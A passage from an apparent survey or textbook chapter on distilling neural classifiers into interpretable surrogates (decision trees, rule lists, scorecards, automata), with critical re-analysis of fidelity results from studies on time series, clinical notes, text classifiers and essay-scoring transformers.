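Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, carry out the whole procedure with event features. They extract four kinds of event from each series: rises and falls, each described by a start time, a duration and an average gradient, and peaks and troughs, each described by a time and a value.

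Two series rarely contain exactly the same event, so the next step groups similar events. For each kind of event, Mekonnen and colleagues pool the events from all the series and run K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. They choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when events lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. K-means relies on distances, so anyone repeating this should first put the parameters on a common scale, or start times in the hundreds will outweigh gradients of less than 1.

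The features are then counts. If $E_i$ is the set of events in series $i$ and $C_j$ is a cluster, the feature is

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{e \in E_i} \mathbf{1}[e \in C_j]$$

An earlier version of the technique, from 1999, recorded only whether a series contained any event from the cluster. Mekonnen and colleagues found that counting those events instead noticeably improved the trees on some datasets.

The tree learns to predict the teacher's label from these counts. Cost-complexity pruning then removes branches that contribute too little for their size, using a penalty $\alpha$ per leaf that works like the $\lambda$ in the general formula for surrogates. The program chose $\alpha$ automatically, and Mekonnen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it manually could have given more readable trees.

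The tests used four two-class datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. ECG200 separates normal heartbeats from heart attacks, and GunPoint separates people drawing a gun from people pointing a finger. FordA and FordB contain engine noise with or without signs of a fault. One teacher was a fully convolutional network, which has three layers of pattern detectors and averages their responses over the whole series. The other added an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its hidden state. The table gives average results for the convolutional teacher. The LSTM-based teacher's average results differ by at most 0.02 in every accuracy, fidelity and robustness score.

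| Dataset | Series | Readings per series | Teacher accuracy | Fidelity | Tree accuracy | Nodes | Depth | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 200 | 96 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 10 | 3 | 0.78 |
| GunPoint | 200 | 150 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 12 | 4 | 0.64 |
| FordA | 4,921 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 42 | 8 | 0.76 |
| FordB | 4,446 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |

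Fidelity between 0.84 and 0.89 is well above the majority baseline, which should be about a half on three of the datasets and about two thirds on ECG200, where normal heartbeats outnumber the others two to one. Event counts also suit the convolutional teacher, because each detector in its last layer covers only 13 consecutive readings, and averaging the responses approximates a count of short patterns. The match is imperfect because the clusters also distinguish events by when they happen, and averaging discards most of that timing information.

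The engine trees are harder to read than the other two. If the node counts include leaves, as is usual, a tree with 42 nodes has about 20 tests. Their size also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 nodes.

Fidelity was 0.03 higher on FordB, the noisier dataset, than on FordA, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Mekonnen and colleagues pooled and re-split each dataset, so the teacher and the tree both learned from noisy series. The comparison therefore does not show what happens when noise appears only after training.

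Robustness is the share of series on which the tree keeps its label after a small perturbation that leaves the teacher's label unchanged. On GunPoint, the tree changed its label in 36% of cases. With two classes, each change turns agreement with the teacher into disagreement, or the reverse. If fidelity was 0.88 on the original series, the tree disagreed with the teacher on 12% of them, so at most 12 of the 36 points were changes to agreement. At least 24 were changes to disagreement, which puts fidelity on the perturbed series at 0.76 or lower. The tree's use of counts is probably part of the reason for these label changes, since a little noise can break one long rise into three short ones.

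The rules also need careful reading, because a cluster's centre can be mistaken for its full range. One published tree for ECG200 tests two counts. Its printed rules overlap, apparently by mistake, but the tree seems to work as follows. It predicts a normal heartbeat if the series has more than 12 rises from a cluster centred on readings 70 to 71. Otherwise, it predicts a heart attack if the series has at most three falls from a cluster centred on readings 23 to 29, and a normal heartbeat if it has more. The rises in the first test cannot all happen between readings 70 and 71, because 13 separate rises with at least one step between each and the next take up at least 25 steps. The cluster must therefore cover a good part of the heartbeat. Printing each cluster's range next to its centre would prevent this misreading.

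### A published result that breaks the bounds

The GunPoint results cannot all come from the same inputs. With a teacher accuracy of $a = 0.99$ and a fidelity of $F = 0.88$, the limits $a + F - 1$ and $1 - |a - F|$ put the tree's accuracy between 0.87 and 0.89, but the reported accuracy is 0.74. With the LSTM-based teacher, the tree's accuracy should be at least 0.86, but the reported value is 0.73. The results for the other three datasets fall within their limits.

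Averaging over runs does not explain the gap, since a minimum that holds in every run also holds for the averages. Rounding accounts for less than 0.02 of it. The sample was very small, however, because the teacher's test set had only 50 of the 200 series, and Mekonnen and colleagues used 70% of those (35) to grow the tree and 30% (15) to test it. The teacher may have done worse on the 15 than on the 50. But for the tree's accuracy to be 0.74 at a fidelity of 0.88, the teacher's accuracy on the 15 would have had to be 0.86 or less. That means about two errors, where its usual rate predicts 0.15. This could easily happen in one run, but not on average over many random splits.

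The study more likely mixes two definitions of accuracy. It formally defines accuracy as the share of correct predictions, but its discussion of the results describes the tree's accuracy as a measure of how well the tree approximates the network. *Explaining Deep Learning Time Series Classification Models* (Mekonnen, Dondio and Longo, 2023), a preliminary study by the same team, replaced the gold labels with the teacher's predictions before splitting the data to train and test the tree. A standard accuracy function applied to such data would measure agreement with the teacher, which is fidelity.

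If the 2024 study did the same, the 0.74 is fidelity on the 15 unseen series, and the 0.88 must come from another set, possibly all 50 series. In that case, the tree would have matched the teacher on about 94% of its 35 training series, since $0.7 \times 0.94 + 0.3 \times 0.74 = 0.88$. This is an ordinary result for a tree on its own training data. The preliminary study has a similar but smaller discrepancy. On CBF, a synthetic dataset with three classes, the network scored 98.0% and fidelity was 87.8%, so the tree should have scored at least 85.8%, but its reported accuracy was 83.7%.

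This explanation is inferred from the published numbers and descriptions, and only the original code could confirm it. If it is right, fidelity on unseen series was 0.73 to 0.81 across the four datasets, not 0.84 to 0.89. Even these lower figures may be slightly too high, because the clustering was done before the split and used all the test series, including those later held out to test the tree. Someone repeating the study should fit the clusters on the tree's training series alone and could use the teacher to label many more series than 35.

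### Trees that follow the hidden state

A recurrent network updates its hidden state with every reading, and someone building a surrogate can model these changes directly if they have access to the states. *MEME* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. It runs the training data through the network, collects the hidden states and clusters them with K-means. It names each cluster after a class if more than 80% of the cluster's members have that class label, and otherwise calls it "uncertain". These named clusters are the method's concepts.

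Next, they fit one small tree per concept. The tree for "uncertain" takes the new reading, and optionally a few earlier ones, and predicts which concept the network will be in next. Finally, they label each concept with the most common class among its members. To classify a series, the surrogate starts in the concept that contains the network's initial state and applies the current concept's tree at each reading. The surrogate resembles a finite automaton in which a decision tree replaces each row of the transition table.

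One test used temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide readings to predict whether a room was occupied. With two concepts and trees of depth 2, the surrogate matched the network's prediction in 95.9% of cases, and the two were almost equally accurate (95.8% and 96.1%). The tree for "occupied" mainly used the light readings, presumably because people switch on the light when they come in.

The other, harder test used a network that predicted death in hospital from 17 clinical variables recorded during a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. With three concepts and trees of depth 3, fidelity was 87.5%, and accuracy fell from the network's 85.5% to 79.7%. Replacing the trees with small neural networks raised fidelity to 91.7%, so some of the loss came from the trees rather than the clustering. But Kazhdan and colleagues used only patients for whom the network's output was at most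 0.2 or at least 0.8. Fidelity on the less certain predictions between those values is unknown and probably lower.

The mortality surrogate also received fewer inputs than its teacher. For each clinical variable, the network had an extra input recording whether staff had measured the value or the software had filled it in. Kazhdan and colleagues left these inputs out of the surrogate because it performed slightly better and was easier to read without them. Whether doctors ordered a test can be a strong clue to how ill they thought the patient was. If the network had learned to use that clue, the surrogate's trees could not have revealed this to an auditor.

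The concept names add little, since "sick" only means that most states in the cluster are associated with the class for patients who die. When Kazhdan and colleagues increased the number of clusters, several had the same name. These may correspond to different kinds of illness, but the method cannot describe the differences in words.

### Merging local explanations

In *L2GTX*, Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) do not use a single tree because, they argue, a global tree offers no control over how well it explains any particular series. They start from LOMATCE, which explains one decision at a time. It alters random segments of a series, labels the altered copies with the teacher, counts their events by cluster and fits a weighted linear model that predicts the teacher's outputs from the counts. The coefficients show which events mattered near that series.

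L2GTX does this for 15 or 30 series per class and merges similar clusters across them. It then selects a limited number of series that together cover the most important clusters, and summarises the events in each cluster by their average timing and size. This produces a short list of typical events for each class. On a dataset of Arabica and Robusta coffee spectra, the events listed for both teachers were concentrated between positions 210 and 240. High peaks there were associated with Robusta, and lower peaks and troughs with Arabica, which fits what chemists report about the two kinds of bean.

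Mekonnen and colleagues define global faithfulness as the average $R^2$ of the local models, which ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83 across six datasets and two teachers. It hardly changed with the amount of merging, and they take this as evidence that merging preserves faithfulness. But this stability is close to automatic, because each $R^2$ describes a local model fitted before merging, and merging can affect the average only by changing which series the method selects. The summary cannot label a new series, so we cannot measure its fidelity as the share of its labels that match the teacher's, as we can for a decision tree.

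### When distilling a tree is cheaper than learning one

All these methods search for a good tree without any guarantee of finding one. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when extracting a tree from a network is provably cheaper than learning it from data. His definition, PAC-distillation ("probably approximately correct"), gives the algorithm the network $f$ and random inputs from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must return a surrogate $g$ with

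$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon$$

In other words, fidelity on $\mathcal{D}$ must be at least $1-\varepsilon$. Ordinary learning has the same goal but uses only labelled examples, whereas a distiller can also query the network and inspect its weights and activations.

Queries alone can make learning much faster. Suppose a network has 100 yes/no inputs but its output depends on only five of them. Learning which five from noisy examples is believed to take on the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, operations. With queries, a learner can take two inputs that get different labels and, in one of them, switch half of the features that differ. The new label shows which half contains a feature that matters, and repeating this about seven times isolates that feature. The whole task takes on the order of a hundred queries.

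Decision trees are harder, and queries are not enough to guarantee a fast method in general. Boix-Adserà therefore adds an assumption about the network's activations. The assumption is that the network computes some small tree, and that for each path $S$ from that tree's root, such as "$x_3$ is true and $x_8$ is false", a weighted sum of its activations $\varphi(x)$ gives the truth value of the conjunction:

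$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x, \text{ with } \lVert w_S \rVert \leq \tau$$

The limit $\tau$ on the size of the weights matters because a network can represent only a limited number of conjunctions with small weights.

The algorithm starts with single conditions and fits a linear model, called a probe, to test whether the activations encode each one. It discards those that fail, extends the rest by one condition and tests the resulting conjunctions, repeating the process with those that pass. Because few conjunctions can pass, the search stays manageable. A second stage builds the best tree from those that passed. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree. For other distributions it also grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee is useful mainly for shallow trees.

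Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 yes/no features. At depth 5, with the most generous search setting, the extracted trees were right on 100% of inputs in four cases and 97% in the fifth. That search tried about 540,000 conjunctions, or 0.02% of those possible. With the tightest setting, the trees were right on only 69% to 81% of inputs. Every network in these experiments had learned from a small tree, so there was always one to find.

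Another theorem shows that if the surrogate family can match every teacher in question as closely as desired, on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ random inputs are enough, however large the family. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 60, up to a constant factor, compared with 5,900 from the classical bound. So few are needed because the distiller already knows the teacher's label for every possible input and uses the sample only to learn which inputs are common. The theorem does not supply a fast algorithm, and it does not apply when the surrogate family contains no near-perfect copy. Finding the best available surrogate may then take many more inputs, and for some families no finite number is enough.

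A heartbeat classifier probably falls outside the favourable case. An ordinary network need not compute a small tree unless its builder trains it to, and the imperfect fidelity on the UCR datasets gives no evidence that those networks did. The theory also assumes yes/no features that the network receives as input, but event counts are computed outside the network.

Networks that repeat a computation can also be hard to distil into a single tree. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the theory to graph neural networks, which update every point of a graph over several rounds. If each round follows a tree of depth $r$, writing out $l$ rounds as a single tree and distilling it can take on the order of $2^{r^l}$ steps. With $r = 3$ and $l = 4$, this is $2^{81}$, a number with 25 digits. The proposed algorithm instead keeps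 the loop and distils the repeated step. A recurrent network also repeats one step for every reading, or 96 times for a heartbeat in ECG200. MEME's surrogate keeps this loop too, applying the same few trees of depth 2 or 3 at each reading.

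## Distilling a text classifier into rules or a scorecard

Rules about words are easier for people to read than rules about heart readings, but a word's effect depends on its neighbours, and a large network can recognise contempt in a sentence where no single word signals it. Someone who distils a text classifier therefore has to decide early whether the rules will refer to words in the input ("the text contains *refund*") or to events inside the network ("some hidden state encodes something like *refund*").

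The choice between rules about words and rules about a network's internal events resembles an old division in rule extraction. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this division. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, fit rules to a network's inputs and outputs, while decompositional methods build them from its internal structure and weights. Rules about words run without the network, and anyone can check their conditions against the text. Rules about internal events can use what the network has computed about a sentence, such as its tone, but applying them requires running the network, and their readability depends on a method for naming vectors.

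### Decision lists over skipgrams

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, combined the two approaches. They explained LSTMs that classified clinical notes or film reviews, using rules about skipgrams, which are short word sequences that may leave gaps. "No infection", for example, is a skipgram of "no sign of infection". The team's earlier method, from *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), worked only for networks that took an unordered collection of words as input. The newer one has four steps:

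1. Measure each word's importance. The network represents a word by a vector called an embedding. Multiply each component of the embedding by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that component, and add up the products.
2. Average the importance of the words in each skipgram of one to four words, with at most two words skipped. Keep the 50 most important skipgrams in each document, and then the 5,000 with the highest total importance across the training set.
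3. Convert each importance to one of five levels: strongly negative, weakly negative, absent, weakly positive or strongly positive.
4. Fit a decision list to the teacher's labels with PART, a program that grows partial decision trees and turns their branches into rules.

Sushil and colleagues measured fidelity on unseen documents as macro-F1, the average of each class's F1 score against the teacher's labels. This suits the clinical data, where only about one patient in ten had sepsis. A surrogate that always predicted "no sepsis" would agree with the teacher on most notes but have a macro-F1 of about 50%.

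| Task | Conditions in the rules | Fidelity (macro-F1) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, discharge notes | Importance of skipgrams | 97.9% | 16 |
| Sepsis, discharge notes | Presence of frequent skipgrams | 61.7% | 825 |
| Sepsis, other notes | Importance of skipgrams | 77.3% | 196 |
| Film reviews | Importance of skipgrams | 80.2% | 87 |
| Film reviews | Presence of single words (Anchors) | 70.3% | 10 |

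The Anchors method collects rules from explanations of single decisions. On the film reviews, it produced rules such as "if *the* is present, negative". It also used far fewer rules, so the comparison was not made at equal complexity.

The rules for discharge notes exposed a fault in the network, which had learned to look for mentions of sepsis by name. One rule predicts sepsis whenever the phrase "sepsis major surgical" has high importance. About 70% of the septic patients' notes mention sepsis by name, compared with 13% of the others. A builder who sees this can delete the direct mentions and retrain the network. The rules describe the network closely, but few hospitals would want to use it because it classifies poorly, with a macro-F1 of only 0.68 against the gold labels.

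However, the fidelity figures probably make the rules look better than they are. Sushil and colleagues define importance relative to the label the network predicted. A word like "dull" pushes towards "negative", so its importance is above zero when the network predicts "negative" and below zero when it predicts "positive". Checking whether "dull" has an importance well above zero is therefore close to checking whether the network predicted "negative".

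An experiment with artificial clinical notes supports the same conclusion. The gold label was "septic" if a note affirmed an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation. For one network, two rules reached a fidelity of 99.97%. Every note that mentioned any of these conditions also mentioned hyperglycemia, so the importance level of that one word could have revealed the network's label. The comparison with frequent skipgrams changed both the choice of phrases and the way of recording them, so it cannot separate their effects. A fairer baseline would use the same 5,000 skipgrams and record only whether each is present.

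### Reading hidden states as words

*J-Miner*, which Gao, Huang and colleagues released in August 2026, uses only events inside the network. Its main teachers are language models with 0.8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to classify one kind of text. Each model receives the text in a prompt ending with "Decision:" and outputs a single token (a word or part of one).

After the last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer to translate it into words. The result is often gibberish, because earlier layers encode information differently from the last one.

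Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a "Jacobian lens". They measure how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer states at the same position and later ones, and average the effect over many texts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$ that translates from layer $\ell$ to the last layer:

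$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before $W_U$. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that such a state, on average, makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that a single token can name.

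Gao and colleagues turn these readings into a surrogate as follows:

1. Run the teacher on a text and apply the lens at every position in it, from layer 14 to layer 22. Read the last layer, 23, directly. Keep the three highest-scoring tokens each time.
2. Pool the tokens from all positions and layers. Remove fragments, words from the prompt and words that name the labels, such as "spam". Each remaining token becomes a yes/no variable for that text, which is active if the token turned up anywhere.
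3. Discard variables that are active in fewer than 3% of texts, and rank the rest by how much their frequency differs between the teacher's two labels.
4. Keep the top $K$ variables, where $K$ is the complexity budget, and fit a rule or a scorecard to the teacher's labels.

With $f(x)$ as the teacher's label, the ranking in step 3 uses the gap

$$\Delta(v) = \big|\Pr[v \text{ active} \mid f(x)=1] - \Pr[v \text{ active} \mid f(x)=0]\big|$$

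Suppose the variable *click* is active in 70% of the messages that the teacher labels spam and in 10% of the others, so $\Delta = 0.6$. The rule "spam if *click* is active" agrees with the teacher on 70% of the messages it labels spam and 90% of the others, an average of 80%. In general, the best rule using only the variable $v$ has an average agreement of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Delta(v)$ over the two classes, so ranking by $\Delta$ puts the best single variables first.

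The Boolean rules join at most five conditions with AND and OR, and a search picks the combination with the highest fidelity on the texts used for fitting. The scorecard computes

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and returns label 1 if $z$ is above zero. Logistic regression supplies the weights. They are decimals, so adding them up by hand is harder than with a scorecard that uses whole numbers.

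One tweet in the sentiment data reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens detects *amazing* at the word "soooo", and this variable raises the score. The variables *bad* and *worse* lower it by more, so the total is −2.255 and the scorecard classifies the tweet as negative, as the teacher does.

### Fidelity by task and by budget

The table gives results on unseen texts for surrogates with a pool of 16 variables. The word scorecard uses the same ranking and fitting procedure, but its variables record which words occur in the text. HateXplain has three classes of posts, and the two SNIPS tasks have three and seven classes of requests to a voice assistant. The other tasks have two classes.

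| Task | Teacher accuracy | Majority baseline | Word scorecard fidelity | Boolean rule fidelity | Internal scorecard fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.0% | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.5% | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Tweet sentiment | 90.5% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
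| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| SNIPS, 3 classes | 100.0% | 33.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| SNIPS, 7 classes | 98.2% | 14.0% | 81.7% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| HateXplain | 62.2% | 47.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 66.0% |

A teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a small surrogate can imitate it. The sarcasm teacher is more accurate than the toxicity teacher, but its scorecard's fidelity is 15 points lower. Sarcasm in a headline may depend on combinations of cues that sixteen yes/no variables cannot represent.

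The budget curve supports this reading. The averages below cover the six two-class tasks.

| Variables | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| SMS spam | 95.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 63.7% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 82.8% |

Four variables are enough for spam. For sarcasm, fidelity still rises by about four points with each of the last two doublings in the number of variables, so a surrogate small enough to read loses far more fidelity on that task.

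Ranking variables one at a time could select near-duplicates such as *bad* and *worse*, but this does little harm when only a few variables are allowed. Gao and colleagues tried every possible pair of variables, and the best pairs averaged 82.1% on unseen texts, one point above the two top-ranked variables. The ranking does matter, since 16 variables taken in random order typically gave about 20 points less fidelity than the top 16.

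The method also worked on other teachers. Across four tasks and six models from four families, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, and the internal scorecard beat the word scorecard by at least 11.5 points every time. All these teachers are small by current standards, with at most about four billion parameters. In the one family tested at three sizes, average fidelity fell from 89.9% for the smallest model to 87.7% for the largest, which is too little evidence for a trend.

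### Is one internal variable as simple as one word?

With 16 variables each, the internal scorecard averages 88.8% on the two-class tasks and the word scorecard averages 71.7%. On the five tasks with enough common words for a longer list, a single internal variable scores higher (80.4%) than 32 words (74.6%).

The budgets are equal only in the number of variables. A word variable records whether one string occurs in the text. An internal variable records whether any of ten layers in a network with 0.8 billion parameters produced a certain token among its top three at any position. The internal variable *bad* may respond to "awful", "a waste of two hours" and many other phrases, but the complexity budget counts it as one item because it leaves out the network's computation.

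The word scorecard is also about the weakest model of its kind, since it uses at most 32 single words and cannot represent phrases like "not good". The results therefore show that internal variables do better when a scorecard can use very few variables, but not how many words or phrases a surrogate would need to match them. Some teachers need only a few, since 32 words reach 94.0% on spam and 16 reach 98.0% on the three-class SNIPS task. On HateXplain, the internal scorecard gains less than a point over the word scorecard. A builder should fit the word scorecard first, because it takes little compute and anyone can check it, and use hidden states only if its fidelity is too low.

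### Copying this classifier or learning the task

A surrogate can agree with its teacher just by being good at the task, so the teacher's errors are a better test of copying. Across the two-class tasks, the teachers made 281 errors on 3,300 unseen texts. The internal scorecards reproduced 186 of them (66.2%) and the word scorecards 143 (50.9%). The published counts imply that the internal scorecards matched about 90% of the teachers' correct decisions, so they describe the teachers much better where the teachers are right.

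The scorecard's weights cannot explain about a third of the classifier's errors to an auditor, because the scorecard labels those cases correctly. The toxicity scorecard reproduced 62 of 87 errors, while the sarcasm scorecard reproduced only 37 of 67.

Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables and refitted the weights to the gold labels. Average fidelity went from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the refitted scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. Fitting the weights to the teacher's labels instead of the gold labels had therefore added almost nothing to fidelity. One reading is that the original scorecards had learned the task itself and little that was specific to the teacher.

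But both versions use the teacher's hidden states as input, and the teacher's labels also determined which variables to keep. A scorecard fitted to the gold labels reproduced more of the teacher's errors than the word scorecard, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to the teacher's labels. The simplest explanation is that the variables themselves contain the errors. If the network misclassifies a joke as an insult, the variable *hate* becomes active, and a scorecard that gives *hate* any sensible weight repeats the mistake.

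The refitting test was also weak. For most tasks, three quarters of the texts used to fit the scorecards were the teacher's own training data, which it had probably learned almost perfectly. If its error rate was zero on those texts and its usual 8.5% on the rest, the teacher's labels and the gold labels would differ on only about 2% of the texts, so scorecards fitted to each would have nearly identical weights. A stronger test would fit both scorecards to texts that the teacher never trained on, which would require new gold labels for those texts.

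An auditor therefore needs to know how many of the teacher's errors the surrogate reproduces, as well as its fidelity. A surrogate that replaces the teacher only has to be accurate, and on some tasks the scorecard matches the teacher or comes close (98.3% against 98.0% on spam, 84.3% against 85.5% on toxicity).

### What the variable names refer to

A variable such as *hate* is usually active in texts that don't contain the word it is named after, though readers will naturally take it to mean that the text contains the word "hate" or expresses hatred. On average, the printed name occurs in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where a variable is active, and for toxicity in 1.5%. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only the activations without a literal match, fidelity was 88.6%, almost the same as with all activations. It fell to 63.3% when they used only the literal matches.

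These figures may overstate how abstract the variables are. A variable counts as literal only if its exact name appears in the text, so *bad* counts as non-literal when the text contains "worst" or "terrible" instead. Some of the advantage may therefore come from covering synonyms, which a word-based surrogate could also do by grouping related words. Nobody has yet compared that kind of surrogate with one built on these variables.

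The names are not needed for high fidelity either. The Jacobian lens averaged 89.9% fidelity on four tasks. The plain logit lens averaged 90.8%, although only 24 of its 64 variables were complete English words and the rest were word fragments or tokens in other scripts. A third readout used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split a hidden state into many components, few of which are active at once. It averaged 91.7%, and its components have no names. The Jacobian lens is thus one or two points lower in fidelity, but people can read its names. Good fidelity does not show that those names are accurate.

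Testing the names requires changing something and observing the effect. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) warns that lenses only observe a network and cannot by themselves establish which states cause its output. To go beyond observation, Gao and colleagues took the active variable with the largest weight in each text and deleted the words where the lens had detected it. If the variable had counted towards "toxic", the teacher's score should then move towards "non-toxic". For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words from the same text.

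In one toxic comment, the lens found *hate* at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words moved the teacher's margin (its "toxic" score minus its "non-toxic" score) from +7.00 to −6.13, reversing its decision. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the decision unchanged.

Most cases were less clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction after 61% of the targeted deletions and 48% of the random ones. The 12-point gap is reliable, since the confidence interval for every task lies above zero. But a prediction of direction has only two likely outcomes, so 61% is modest. On the film reviews, the figure was 51%. The test also left out more than a third of the texts, for instance because no variable was active or because the deletion would have removed at least half the words. Deleting a word changes many hidden states at once, so even a correct prediction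 shows only that the word mattered. Changing the one hidden state without changing the text would test the variable itself.

### A text reader that agrees more and explains less

The internal scorecard cannot replace the teacher because it needs the teacher's hidden states for every decision. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a separate text reader, a network with 33 million parameters that predicts the 16 variables directly from the text. The scorecard then computes the label from the predicted variables, using the same weights as before.

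Despite the reader's mistakes, fidelity rose on average from 88.8% to 91.1%, and to 93.3% when the reader also learned to predict the teacher's soft labels during training. But the reader trained with soft labels was worse at predicting the variables, with an F1 of 0.655 against 0.686 for the reader trained on the variables alone. The soft-label reader got all 16 variables right for only 17% of the texts, and got an average of 4.2 wrong per text.

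The direction of the mistakes explains this. When the soft-label reader changed the scorecard's total, it moved the total towards the teacher's label 91% of the time. The changes turned a disagreement with the teacher into an agreement in 8.3% of texts and did the reverse in 3.9%, which accounts for the gain of 4.4 points. In effect, the reader had learned to predict the teacher's label and was encoding that prediction in the variables.

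For the tweet about *Twilight*, the reader trained on the variables alone dropped *amazing* and activated seven extra negative variables, which moved the total from −2.255 to −8.782. The label is still right, but someone who reads the scorecard would conclude that the teacher detected nothing positive in the tweet and much that was negative. Sarcasm shows the same effect on a larger scale, where the soft-label reader raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3% but had an F1 of only 0.363 on the variables.

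Gao and colleagues also trained a network of the same size to predict the teacher's label without any variables or scorecard. It reached 92.8%, and they found no significant difference between it and the soft-label reader on any task. The scorecard therefore barely constrained the reader. The last step of such a system is transparent, but an opaque network supplies every value it adds up. The system's builder should report separately how well it reproduces the variables and the labels.

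### Surrogates for a transformer that scores essays

A builder can also measure properties of the whole text, such as average sentence length, instead of using words or hidden states. Hemenway and Wolfe did this in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (November 2026). Their teacher models are transformers that score school essays for Expression or for Conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics). They trained a separate model for each trait on each of three essay prompts, with about 12,700 essays per prompt.

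This is regression, so $R^2$ measures fidelity. At an $R^2$ of 0.81, the surrogate's typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.44$ standard deviations of the teacher's scores. At an $R^2$ of 0.95, it is about 0.22.

Hemenway and Wolfe computed 61 features for each essay. Some are simple measurements of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure or punctuation, and others combine several measurements under names such as "analytical sophistication". They then compared four ways of using them:

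| Features given to the surrogate | Surrogate | $R^2$ across the six teachers | Essays used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of six groups chosen in advance | Linear | 0.33–0.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Averages of clusters of correlated features | Linear | 0.26–0.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Up to eight factors from a factor analysis | Linear | 0.43–0.86 | Same as for fitting |
| All 61 separately | Random forest | 0.81–0.95 | Held out |

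Only the random forest was tested on unseen essays, but this hardly affects the comparison. A linear model with ten or fewer inputs cannot overfit 12,700 essays by much, and any overfitting would have favoured the linear models. A more serious problem is that no linear model was given all 61 features. The forest may have performed better because it can represent thresholds and interactions, or because averaging had removed useful information from the other three models' inputs. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they cannot tell which. If the second explanation is right, an ordinary scorecard with 61 or fewer terms might have done nearly as well and would have been much easier to read.

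Hemenway and Wolfe mainly recommend establishing a surrogate's fidelity before interpreting it. The six groups chosen in advance are the easiest to discuss with a teacher or a parent, but the model built on them fails to explain between 43% and 67% of the variation in the scores, so its coefficients would mostly describe the surrogate rather than the classifier. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore chose the surrogate by its $R^2$ and only then asked which features mattered. They set no minimum $R^2$, so their rule ranks the candidates but can't determine whether the best one is good enough.

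Following the rule led them to an opaque surrogate, a forest of 100 trees with depth up to 10, which allows about 100,000 leaves in total. To interpret the forest, they used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, and averaged the size of each feature's share over the test essays. The explanation is therefore two steps away from the teacher, because SHAP describes the forest and the forest imitates the transformer.

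"Cohesion strength" was the most important feature for all six teachers. It combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so part of its importance may be due to length. Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features, although vocabulary mattered relatively more for Expression and sentence structure for Conventions.

Hemenway and Wolfe then checked the 15 most important features against the scoring rubrics, using a list of matches that one researcher had drawn up. For Expression, features that matched the rubric carried 90% to 95% of the importance. For Conventions, they carried only 12% to 18%, and cohesion and completeness were again prominent. The Conventions teachers may reward long, connected essays more than correct grammar. But the list of matches may also be incomplete, and the grammar features were crude. One checked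 only certain patterns of subject–verb agreement. If pupils who write longer essays also make fewer mistakes, a forest without good measures of grammar can reproduce much of a grammar score from length and cohesion alone. Adding accurate counts of spelling and grammar errors to the 61 features and refitting the forest would help separate these explanations.

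## Extracting a finite automaton from the network

A scorecard's total does not depend on the order of its cues, and event counts also lose most of the order. A finite automaton reads the symbols in order, and its current state is all it retains of them. Its diagram therefore shows which evidence the surrogate keeps or discards after each symbol.

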